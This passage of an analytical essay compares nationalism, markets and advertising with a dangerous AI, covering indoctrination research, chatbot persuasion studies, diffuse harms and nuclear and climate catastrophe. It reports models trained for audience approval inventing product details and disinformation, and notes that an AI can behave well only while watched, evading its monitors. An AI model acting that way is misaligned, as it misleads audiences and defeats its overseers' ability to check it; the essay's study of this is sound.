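France is the classic example of people acquiring a national identity. Official figures from 1863 suggest that about a quarter of the population spoke no French. The historian Eugen Weber argued in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) that schools, military service and better roads turned villagers who identified with their own region into people who thought of themselves as French. In *Imagined Communities* (1983), Benedict Anderson stressed the role of printing. Someone who reads a national newspaper knows that thousands of strangers are reading the same stories that morning, and can picture them all as one people.

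War can increase loyalty within days. President George W. Bush's Gallup approval rating rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later. It had fallen back to about 60% by early 2003, so such a surge can fade if nothing sustains it.

What children learn at school can last much longer. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare more than 5,000 Germans of different ages. Among those who had grown up under the Nazis, the share of committed antisemites was two to three times as high as in the population as a whole. People who were older still, and had finished school before Hitler took power, were less antisemitic, so old age does not explain the difference. The effect was strongest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before the First World War. The study measures hatred of a minority, which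 is only part of what the Nazis taught as national loyalty, but the effect lasted half a century after the regime fell, even though its successors taught the opposite.

David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) studied the effect of propaganda from the radio station RTLM, which urged Rwanda's Hutu majority to attack the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so he could compare similar places with and without it. He estimated that the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence. Some of them lived in villages without reception but near places that had it, so the effect spread from person to person. The estimate implies that about 90% of the violence had other causes, including orders from officials and pressure from neighbours.

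Indoctrination can also backfire. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that Nazi radio broadcasts won support in places with a history of antisemitism but reduced it where there had been little. After the First World War, some American states banned German from schools, hoping to make German-American children more patriotic. Vasiliki Fouka found that the affected children in Ohio and Indiana were later less likely to volunteer in the Second World War and more likely to marry other German Americans.

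So nationalism seems more able than advertising to change what people want, especially if it reaches them young and builds on what their community already believes. But as with manufactured doubt, the most powerful effects come from organisations that someone controls, even if nobody controls nationalism as a whole. Ministries write curricula, for example, and governments license radio stations.

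### Training AI to win an audience

AI can now write advertisements and political messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another model played 20 audience members with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on the audience's stated reasons.

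The table shows the results for that variant. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the untrained version in 55% of contests.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
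| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but an invented detail sometimes won. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Training selected for such details in one round, whereas the selection that let the careless firms outgrow the careful ones took fifty years.

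The increases look larger in the paper's summary, which reports a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation. This is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also tested one of the sales models on people, who preferred its pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases. Real customers might be harder to fool over time, since someone who buys the watch case will find out what it is made of.

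### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a television commercial, a chatbot can answer objections. In the largest experiment so far, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. On average, a conversation moved people's opinions about 9 points on a 100-point scale towards the position the model argued for. When the researchers combined the most effective techniques, the shift was about 16 points, and about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Around 40% of the effect remained a month later.

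The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. This is some evidence against the fear that personalised messages are uniquely powerful, though the models knew far less about the participants than a company with years of their data would. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and in the most persuasive setting about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. El and Zou's small models had shown the same tendency when competing for simulated audiences.

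Opinions on issues are easier to change than votes. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before the 2024 American presidential election and found that one arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effect was modest, but roughly four times the one they cite for traditional campaign advertisements.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, which most voters would not choose to do. Persuasion can also improve people's judgement. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had a model argue with believers in conspiracy theories, using evidence against each person's particular theory. The believers' confidence in their theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

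Advertising gives companies a reason to use this ability. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* warned in 2024 that users would struggle to tell whether a chatbot had recommended a product because it was a good answer or because the manufacturer had paid. In an experiment that year, Brian Tang and colleagues slipped product placements into a chatbot's replies, and many of the 179 participants failed to notice. Participants rated the replies with unlabelled advertising more highly, but found the practice manipulative once they learned of it.

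Companies have since begun to sell such advertising in a more open form. In December 2025, Meta started using people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let advertisers influence what ChatGPT says. Anthropic said the same month that it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising.

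A labelled advertisement below an answer resembles the ones in search results, and there is little reason to expect it to be much more persuasive. Training a model to increase sales would be more dangerous, because the advertising would then be part of the answer, with nothing separate to label.

### Beliefs, wants and attention

The evidence is strongest that these systems can change what people notice. A few small news outlets can shift a national conversation, and magazines that carried cigarette advertisements were less likely to cover the risks of smoking. Companies can also change beliefs, but the effects are usually small or temporary unless they can keep repeating the message without much contradiction. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who said smoking causes lung cancer rose from 41% to 92%, even though the tobacco industry, one of the richest in the world, was paying to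 prevent it.

The best evidence of changes in what people want comes from childhood, habit and addiction. The tobacco industry, for example, sells a drug that makes smokers want cigarettes against their own judgement. Most smokers intend to quit, so the industry has not persuaded them that smoking is good.

People can also keep a harmful system going when their judgement is sound. Many of the students stayed on TikTok even though they would have paid for everyone to leave, and they had no false belief to correct.

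## Are they harder to see than a single adversary?

Writers who compare social systems with a dangerous AI often add that most of the harm these systems do alarms nobody, whereas people would quickly notice an enemy that did the same damage. This is the argument's fifth premise, and testing it means separating three failures. People may not notice a harm, they may notice it without seeing its cause, or they may know the cause and still do nothing. A student who stays on TikTok while wishing it would disappear has at least noticed the problem. If people know the cause and do nothing, the system is not hard to see, and something else must explain their inaction, such as a collective trap.

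### Motives in moving triangles

People readily see intentions, even where there are none. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door, and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a woman.

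Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Even students who thought the other two shapes had provoked it by teasing it generally described it as a bully. *When shapes are more than shapes* reviews later work on the effect, which researchers have since produced with clips of 13 to 23 seconds and plots without conflict.

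The students also agreed that the shapes were moving the door, rather than the reverse. Heider and Simmel explained that the door never moved unless a shape was touching it, while the shapes often moved by themselves. A market never moves by itself either, because every change in it is somebody buying, selling or refusing to. An observer who reasons the same way will therefore attribute whatever happens to particular people, as Steinbeck's tenant does when he looks for someone to shoot.

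This suggests that people will misidentify the cause of a diffuse harm, but not that they will miss the harm. The historian Steven Kaplan found that many people in eighteenth-century France explained grain shortages as a plot by officials and merchants to starve them. They had noticed that bread was expensive, but they blamed particular people for it, when much of the cause was bad harvests and changes in the rules of the grain trade.

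People also react more strongly to a culprit they can pick out. In an experiment published in 2005, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein let participants punish a player who had behaved selfishly in a game. The participants were harsher if they already knew the player's number, although they knew nothing else about the player. A year later, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that global warming fails to alarm us partly because nobody is plotting it, and noted that Americans worried more about anthrax than about influenza, which kills far more people.

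However, it may be sensible to react more strongly to an adversary. A terrorist who gets away with one attack may plan a worse one, which the flu cannot do. People who respond more to a murder than to an equally deadly accident have not necessarily overlooked the accident.

### What people take to be normal

Slow changes provide better evidence for the premise. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) compared local temperatures in the United States with more than two billion social media posts. People remarked on unusual temperatures at first but stopped after a few years of them, and their idea of normal weather seemed to come from the previous two to eight years. The wording of their posts suggested that the same temperatures still put them in a worse mood. The University of Leeds' *Feeling threatened feeling ready and being ready* (2026) reports that people's expectations about future weather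 risks closely follow their past experience, especially recent experience.

A harm can also escape notice because everybody suffers it. By the 1960s, forty years of leaded petrol had helped put lead into the blood of practically every American, and scientists close to the industry took the usual level to be natural. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that it was about 100 times the natural level. A doctor could not have discovered this by comparing Americans with one another, because they all had the extra lead. Herbert Needleman showed in 1979 that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests, so comparing people with different exposures did eventually reveal part of the harm.

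Chemists can measure lead, but nobody has a comparable measurement of what a lifetime of advertising does to people. The premise that distributed systems are harder to see than a single adversary is most plausible for harms like this, if they exist. But the same lack of evidence makes it difficult to show that they do.

Institutions can become so familiar that people stop noticing them. In *Banal Nationalism* (1995), the social psychologist Michael Billig observed that people notice a flag waved by a crowd but not one that hangs outside a public building every day. He argued that citizens of established nations tend to associate nationalism with foreigners and extremists, and to call their own version patriotism.

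Disaster researchers meet a similar problem. Nathaniel Cooke's introduction to their ideas describes a model that traces disasters back to root causes such as economic systems and ideologies. People often overlook these causes because they are far away, lie in the distant past or seem too obvious to question. When an earthquake destroys a village, it is easier to see that the ground shook than to find out why the villagers were living in badly built houses.

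### "Unsexy" risks and "boring" apocalypses

Specialists may have the same blind spot. Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" ones, such as an asteroid strike or a hostile AI, and "unsexy" ones, such as climate change. Cooke summarises the differences:

| | "Sexy" risks | "Unsexy" risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who studies them | An obvious discipline, such as astronomy for asteroids | Several disciplines, none of them clearly in charge |
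| How they develop | Suddenly, within hours or a few years | Gradually, while people's idea of normal shifts |
| What drives them | Often advanced technology, which may also be the cure | Ordinary behaviour and attitudes |

In her conference talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann (2018) said that sexy risks get more money and attention, while people neglect unsexy ones, play them down or relabel them as something else. She thinks this difference in treatment is not necessarily rational and that some unsexy risks may be much more urgent. Most distributed social systems would be unsexy by her criteria.

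Some funding fits her account. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, calculated that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had given $196 million to projects on risks from AI (not all of which concerned existential risk), $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks. But a single funder is a poor guide to what society notices. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that in 2021 alone, donors worldwide gave between $7.5 billion and $12.5 billion to limit climate change. A grant-maker might reasonably leave climate change to them and fund work on risks that receive less money.

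Kuhlemann's main example, overpopulation, is also weak. She considers it the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk, and Cooke reports that the vast majority of researchers in the field do not take it seriously. Yet Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) sold about two million copies, and the Chinese government limited most couples to one child from 1980, partly out of fear of population growth. Since the 1960s, the average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five to less than two and a half. Researchers who pay little attention to overpopulation today may have looked at the problem and concluded it was shrinking.

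*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) gives a more general reason why such dangers escape attention. It divides a risk into a hazard (what kills us), a vulnerability (how we die) and exposure (what brings the two together). Existential risk researchers have concentrated on hazards, such as asteroids and engineered viruses. Vulnerabilities may cause no obvious harm until a hazard arrives. For example, competition and globalisation have led farmers around the world to depend on the same few staple crops, which causes little trouble until a disease attacks one of them.

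Liu and colleagues consider the lack of widely shared words for such vulnerabilities a vulnerability too. The gap seems to persist among specialists, since *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, 2025) recommends that the field build more connections with neighbouring ones, including the study of systemic risk. However, Liu and colleagues distinguish institutions that fail to discover a risk from those that fail to coordinate against a known one. They put climate change in the second group, so a "boring" danger need not be hidden.

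### Ants and anteaters

The essayist Valentine offered the boldest version of the premise in 2022, writing for readers worried about AI. Valentine argued that superhuman intelligence had already begun to rise, but running on human brains instead of computers. These intelligences are egregores, which are ideologies, movements and similar collective forces that compete for land, money, political power and, above all, people's minds.

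Valentine explained why we don't recognise these forces by comparing us to ants attacked by an anteater. The ants can tell that something is wrong and rush about trying to deal with it, but none of them perceives the anteater as a creature because its smell and size are wrong. People likewise feel the effects of collective forces without recognising a living thing behind them, because these forces have no body or cells.

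Valentine then argued that the forces work through schools, parents and the media to shape the minds of the people who would have to notice them. In Valentine's view, the forces benefit when people become numb, lose touch with practical reality and repeat what they are supposed to say. This numbness has little to do with intelligence, and a clever person in this state will use that cleverness to dismiss a danger such as AI. Anyone who tries to align an AI may also be serving whichever force has already captured them. Valentine therefore wanted people to clear their own minds first, and doubted that individuals could do much more than choose which collective forces to support, for instance through what they read.

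One of Valentine's examples suggests that these systems can be difficult to deal with even when their causes are easy to see. Americans still have to file tax returns every year, although existing technology could make this much easier. Valentine accepted that lobbying had caused this but argued that no villain was behind it, because a chief executive of the tax software company who stopped serving its interests would lose the job. That may be true, but the lobbying was not hidden. In 2013, ProPublica described how Intuit, which makes TurboTax, had fought simpler filing. The government introduced a free online filing service in 2024 and dropped it before the 2026 filing season, and information about who had opposed it was publicly available.

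One reader objected that the people who had contributed most to AI alignment had concentrated on concrete questions rather than on fighting collective forces, and that most of them would dislike thinking in those terms. A defender of the essay answered that these people tended to be free of such forces already. This answer is plausible, but it can make the theory impossible to refute. If doing good work proves that someone is free of these forces, no one who does good work can count as a counterexample.

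Another reader mentioned superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who read more news than most people without any apparent damage to their judgement. Valentine replied that forecasters find out whether they were right, just as basketball players see whether the ball goes in, whereas astrologers avoid that test. Superforecasters are also a selected group, since anyone the news had badly misled would never have earned the title. Valentine's reply still makes the theory testable, because it implies that collective forces should distort people's judgement most on questions where they learn slowly, or never, that they were wrong.

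A third objection, to the remedy, was that movements that set out to free themselves from society's bad ideas before doing anything else have nearly always ended up with worse ones. The founders of modern science, by contrast, wanted to know how objects fall and how animals evolve, and developed better habits of thought along the way. Another reader asked how Valentine's own project avoided being one more collective force. Valentine did not claim that all such forces were bad, and cited the birth of science as a good one, but people choosing between them still need a way to tell the good from the bad.

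### A century and a half of critics

If capitalism is a threat, many of the people it threatens have written books about it. Karl Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, and by the early 1980s governments that claimed to follow him ruled about a third of the world's people. Economists and sociologists have studied markets for just as long, and trade unions and political parties have organised millions of people against their effects. In 2025, only 54% of Americans told Gallup that they had a positive image of capitalism.

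Nationalism has had equally prominent opponents. In 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority, so that neither could prepare for war against the other. His proposal led to what is now the European Union. Critics of advertising have won some victories too. Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, an attack on advertisers' use of psychology, became a bestseller in 1957. Sweden bans television advertising aimed at children under 12, and São Paulo, Brazil's largest city, banned billboards in 2007.

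People can see a system clearly and still give way to it. In July 1914, Germany's Social Democrats, who had an elaborate theory of how nationalism divided workers, organised demonstrations against war across the country. On 4 August, their members of parliament voted to fund the war. Some feared a Russian invasion, some feared that the government would ban the party, and some felt the same patriotism as everyone else. The vote is good evidence that nationalism is powerful, but not that it is hard to see, because the Social Democrats were well aware of it.

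The critics may still have missed a great deal, because someone can know that markets can do harm without knowing what a particular market is doing. The gradual spread of careless firms and the TikTok trap are both easy to miss, but a researcher who asks the right question can find them, and the system does nothing to stop the researcher.

### An adversary that hides

An AI that understands what its overseers are looking for can behave well only while they watch. Markets cannot do this, though companies within them can. The tobacco industry, for example, manufactured doubt about evidence that its own scientists accepted. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a capable AI than for a market. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that frontier models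 are becoming harder to monitor. On this point, the comparison supports the view that AI is the harder danger to see.

Many people already worry about AI, however. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. No AI has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, so most were worrying about something they had only imagined or heard about. This gives the premise some support, because a machine that turns against people is easier to picture than a gradual change in a market. But respondents give up nothing by saying they are concerned, and many might say the same about climate change or nuclear war. A fair test would be to ask the same people about an AI and a social system that experts considered equally dangerous.

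The poll also measures concern about AI in general. Someone may fear AI and still not notice that a particular model is deceiving its developers, just as someone may dislike capitalism and not know which product is poisoning them.

### Climate change, failure by failure

Climate change is a useful case because historians can date when scientists and governments learned each part of it.

| Failure | Approximate dates | What ended it |
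|---|---|---|
| Not noticing the harm | Late 1800s to 1965 | Scientists advising the American president warned that warming could be harmful |
| Noticing it without being sure of the cause | 1965 to 1995 | The UN's climate panel found a discernible human influence |
| Knowing the cause without doing enough | 1995 to today | Nothing yet |

The boundaries are rough, partly because the theory came before the observations. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C, but he expected this to take a very long time and thought it would be pleasant. In 1938, Guy Callendar, an English engineer, used records from 147 weather stations to show that the world had warmed over the previous fifty years. He attributed the warming to carbon dioxide, but most experts doubted him. Callendar also expected the warming to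 be good for people, so he didn't see it as a threat.

After 1965, the remaining doubt was mainly about whether the warming had begun to exceed natural variation. In its first report, in 1990, the UN panel said that scientists might need another decade or more to be certain. In 1995, it concluded that the balance of evidence pointed to human influence. Campaigns by the fossil fuel industry kept part of the public unsure for much longer.

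Some economists understood why a market would produce too much carbon dioxide almost twenty years before the UN panel agreed that the gas was already changing the climate. In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed taxes to correct for unpriced harms such as factory smoke. In 1977, William Nordhaus applied the idea to carbon dioxide and calculated what the tax should be.

About half of all the carbon dioxide people have released by burning fossil fuels has come since 1995, when the cause of global warming was already known. The delay in noticing still mattered, because countries had meanwhile built their power stations, cities and transport around coal and oil, which made it more expensive to change course.

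Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs only thirteen years after the first warning. The danger from CFCs was as diffuse and hard to see as the danger from carbon dioxide, and it had no villain either, but CFCs were much easier to replace. This suggests that diffuseness and the lack of a villain are not the main reasons people respond slowly to a danger.

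## Could they cause an existential catastrophe?

The argument's sixth premise is that these systems are powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe. A huge death toll does not by itself make a catastrophe existential. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century.

### From nationalism to famine

Nationalism can make a government more willing to fight over territory and less able to back down, because voters may treat any concession as a betrayal. India and Pakistan each have about 170 nuclear warheads or slightly more. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, the two countries attacked each other for four days. Neither used a nuclear weapon, and both governments claimed victory.

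Most of the deaths from a nuclear war might come later and far from the explosions. Nuclear explosions start fires in cities, and large enough fires could lift soot high into the atmosphere. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, soot at that height stays above the weather and takes years to come down. While it is there, it blocks sunlight, and crops fail in countries that had no part in the war.

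Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) put six amounts of soot into models of the climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people would have no food by the end of the second year. The table shows three of their scenarios.

| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
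| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures cover the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010, so even the worst case leaves enough food for about 1.4 billion of them. Australia would do better than most countries because its people could live largely on wheat, which still grows there in the model. A war like this would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would become an existential catastrophe only if something else killed the survivors or kept them from rebuilding.

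The estimates could also be much too high. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, reports that nobody knows how well modern cities would burn, and that published estimates range from too little for a nuclear winter to enough to guarantee one. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, expect milder effects, but outsiders cannot check their calculations because the data and code are not easily available. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, found that uncertainty grows with every step from the first explosion to the famine. It also criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. Its own scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the worst case above.

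PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* describes a newer model of corn in which world production falls by 7% after a regional war and by 80% after a large one. This supports the link between soot and hunger. But the researchers assumed about the same amounts of soot as Xia and colleagues, so the result does not help settle whether the cities would burn.

Xia and colleagues also assumed that countries would stop trading food. Jehn cites later work in which trade continues and people quickly switch to foods such as seaweed, greenhouse crops and protein grown in bioreactors. Together, these measures could prevent many of the famine deaths, and possibly all of them. But governments might restrict trade. During the rice crisis of 2007–08, India, Vietnam and other exporters limited sales to protect their own people, and the world price roughly tripled within months. Nationalism could therefore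 help start the war and then keep food from people in other countries.

Limits on nuclear weapons have weakened. New START, the last treaty restricting the long-range arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump declined a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits, and no negotiations had begun by December.

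On 19 November 2026, Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association points out that in 2022 their countries, along with Britain and France, made the same statement and also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

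On the other hand, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, though nationalism did not disappear in between. Governments can evidently reduce the danger from nuclear war without first getting rid of the nationalism that might lead them into one.

### From markets to extreme warming

When market prices leave out the damage from carbon dioxide, people will burn too much fossil fuel. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have neglected the worst possible consequences of climate change, including the collapse of societies worldwide and eventual human extinction.

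Part of their case is that warming has "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely but not as unlikely as a bell curve would suggest. The UN's climate panel judged in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the planet by 2 to 5°C, which leaves about a one-in-twenty chance of more than 5°C. Damage probably rises faster than temperature, so a small chance of extreme warming could account for much of the expected harm.

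Kemp and colleagues also note that changes in climate played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies, and in all five great mass extinctions. People are now adding carbon to the air faster than at any time in the geological record, and by 2100 they may pass thresholds that set off earlier extinctions.

Many researchers still doubt that warming alone could end humanity, for several reasons:

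- **The hottest scenarios are becoming less likely.** They assume that the world will burn far more coal than now seems plausible. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.
- **Some places would stay habitable.** Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that heat and humidity would make some regions deadly to anyone outdoors at about 7°C of warming. At 11 or 12°C, those regions would include most places where people now live, but not all of them.
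- **Mammals have lived through hot periods.** About 50 million years ago, the world was more than 10°C warmer than it was before people began burning coal, and mammals flourished.
- **Warming is slow compared with a war.** People have decades in which to move, change their crops and cut emissions.

The third point is the weakest, because those mammals had much longer to adapt and did not depend on crops such as wheat. Even so, it is hard to see how heat would kill the last few million people in Canada or New Zealand.

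Kemp and colleagues are concerned with famine, disease and war as well as heat, so their argument does not depend on heat killing everyone. In one of their scenarios, with high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion people live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. Some of those places are in nuclear-armed India and Pakistan. Warming might do the most damage by making a nuclear war more likely, or by leaving people too poor and divided to recover from one.

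It is also unclear how much of global warming is due to markets. The Soviet Union abolished most private enterprise, yet in the 1980s it emitted more carbon dioxide per person than Britain or France. Any large industrial economy with cheap coal might have burned it. Markets have also helped make solar panels about 90% cheaper since 2010, although government subsidies were responsible for much of the early progress.

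### Does advertising have a route?

Advertising does not seem able to cause extinction directly. Cigarette advertising has helped kill a great many people, but the world's population kept growing. Advertising may also encourage people to buy things whose production warms the planet, but that is part of how markets could cause a catastrophe.

Advertising could instead weaken people's ability to respond to some other danger. Oil companies' advertisements cast doubt on climate science, and apps that sell advertising take up attention that people might otherwise give to politics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a deadly engineered virus will appear and a 90% chance that people would contain it in time. If advertising lowers the chance of containment to 89%, the chance of an uncontained outbreak rises from 0.2% to 0.22%. A small effect on judgement therefore adds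 little risk when the danger is already unlikely. If advertising lowered the chance of containment to 60%, the risk would quadruple to 0.8%. The experiments on commercials and campaign advertisements suggest that the effect is closer to the smaller one, though they cannot measure a lifetime of exposure.

Social systems might also cause what Bostrom calls a "whimper", a gradual and irrevocable loss of what we value. Advertising could slowly teach people to want things that are bad for them until nobody remembered wanting anything else. But the change would have to be permanent, and it is hard to see what would make it so. Governments have banned cigarette commercials and billboards, and each generation wants somewhat different things from the last.

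### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers have better tools for analysing dangers that act through other dangers. Liu and colleagues express existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The factors are multiplied because all three matter. A flood, for example, harms nobody if every house is on a hill. They argue that a single overwhelming hazard would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but that several lesser events could produce the same result.

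They also classify vulnerabilities by origin. Some come from human nature, some from neglect or mistaken policies, and some are created on purpose, as in nuclear deterrence. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit their missile defences, which left their cities open to attack so that neither would dare to strike first.

Cremer and Kemp recommend adding a fourth element, the response, because attempts to reduce a danger can create new ones. One example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. This might be fairly safe by itself, but if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the decades of warming it had prevented could happen within a few years.

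| | Hazard | Vulnerability | Exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalism | Encourages governments to build weapons and fight over territory | Export bans can leave food importers without supplies | Alliances can draw more countries into a war | Rivals share less information and help |
| Markets and the fossil-fuel industry | Add carbon dioxide to the air | Companies save money by keeping few spare parts and small stocks | Trade can carry a shortage from one country to many | Companies lobby against limits but also develop substitutes |
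| Advertising | Adds a little through extra consumption | May reduce trust in accurate information | Little effect | Can spread doubt and delay action |

The table does not show how large any of these effects are.

### Slow damage and fragile supply chains

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are sudden and overwhelming, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken a society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. She developed the idea for AI, but compares it to the gradual build-up of greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons.

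Her main example is an imagined 2040 in which AI-generated propaganda has ruined public discussion, hackers break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. Advertising is most dangerous in a scenario like this, because it could contribute to the loss of trust even if it didn't trigger the catastrophe itself.

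Accumulating harms could plausibly cause a collapse, but the claim that humanity could not recover needs a separate argument. Kasirzadeh contrasts her accumulative view with that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. The two views may be closer than they look, since an accumulative catastrophe also has a moment after which recovery is impossible. They differ mainly on which earlier events deserve attention.

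In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim explains how the slow weakening could happen. He suggests that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, societies will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. A traditional farm needed a family, draft animals and a blacksmith, and could borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and if these fail, its neighbours may be unable to help because they depend on the same ones.

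Suppose a farm needs 20 things, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This is a little less than the 20% sum of the separate risks, because two things sometimes fail in the same year. If the farm has a spare for everything, and the spares also fail independently, each pair has a 0.01% chance of failing together, and the farm's risk falls to about 0.2%.

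Spares are cheap in this example, so a sensible farmer would buy them. Competition can discourage this, just as it helped the careless firms outgrow the careful ones, because a farmer without spares has lower expenses in most years and can undercut a neighbour who has them.

Manheim says that his hypothesis depends on three assumptions: new technology will keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport; economic growth will not make backups easily affordable; and some weaknesses will remain hard to find. He acknowledges that computer networks are a partial exception, because engineers designed them to survive failures. Markets sometimes pay for resilience too, as when companies hold larger stocks after a shortage. Even if Manheim is right about collapse, survivors with simpler farms might be able to start again, so his hypothesis supports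 a risk of catastrophe more strongly than one of extinction.

### Which one is the risk?

If nationalism starts a nuclear war, a list of existential risks could include nationalism, nuclear war or both. Including both creates a problem, which invented probabilities help to show. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10%, that it would be 4% without nationalism, and that 5% of nuclear wars would end in an existential catastrophe.

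| | Chance of nuclear war | Chance that one causes an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| World with nationalism and nuclear weapons | 10% | 0.5% |
| Same world without nationalism | 4% | 0.2% |
| Same world without nuclear weapons | 0% | 0% |

Getting rid of nationalism would lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points, and getting rid of nuclear weapons by 0.5. Someone who lists these as two separate risks and adds them up gets 0.8%, which is more than the whole risk of 0.5% because they have double-counted the wars that need both nationalism and nuclear weapons.

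Both figures are correct, because each measures what one change would achieve. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, so removing either would prevent it. The figures are useful for choosing between changes but should not be added together.

The answer also depends on what would replace the thing removed. If people who gave up nationalism took up another cause that was almost as warlike, the chance of war might fall only to 8%, and the risk would fall by 0.1 points instead of 0.3. Similarly, removing an industry might reduce the risk less if its customers would buy from someone else.

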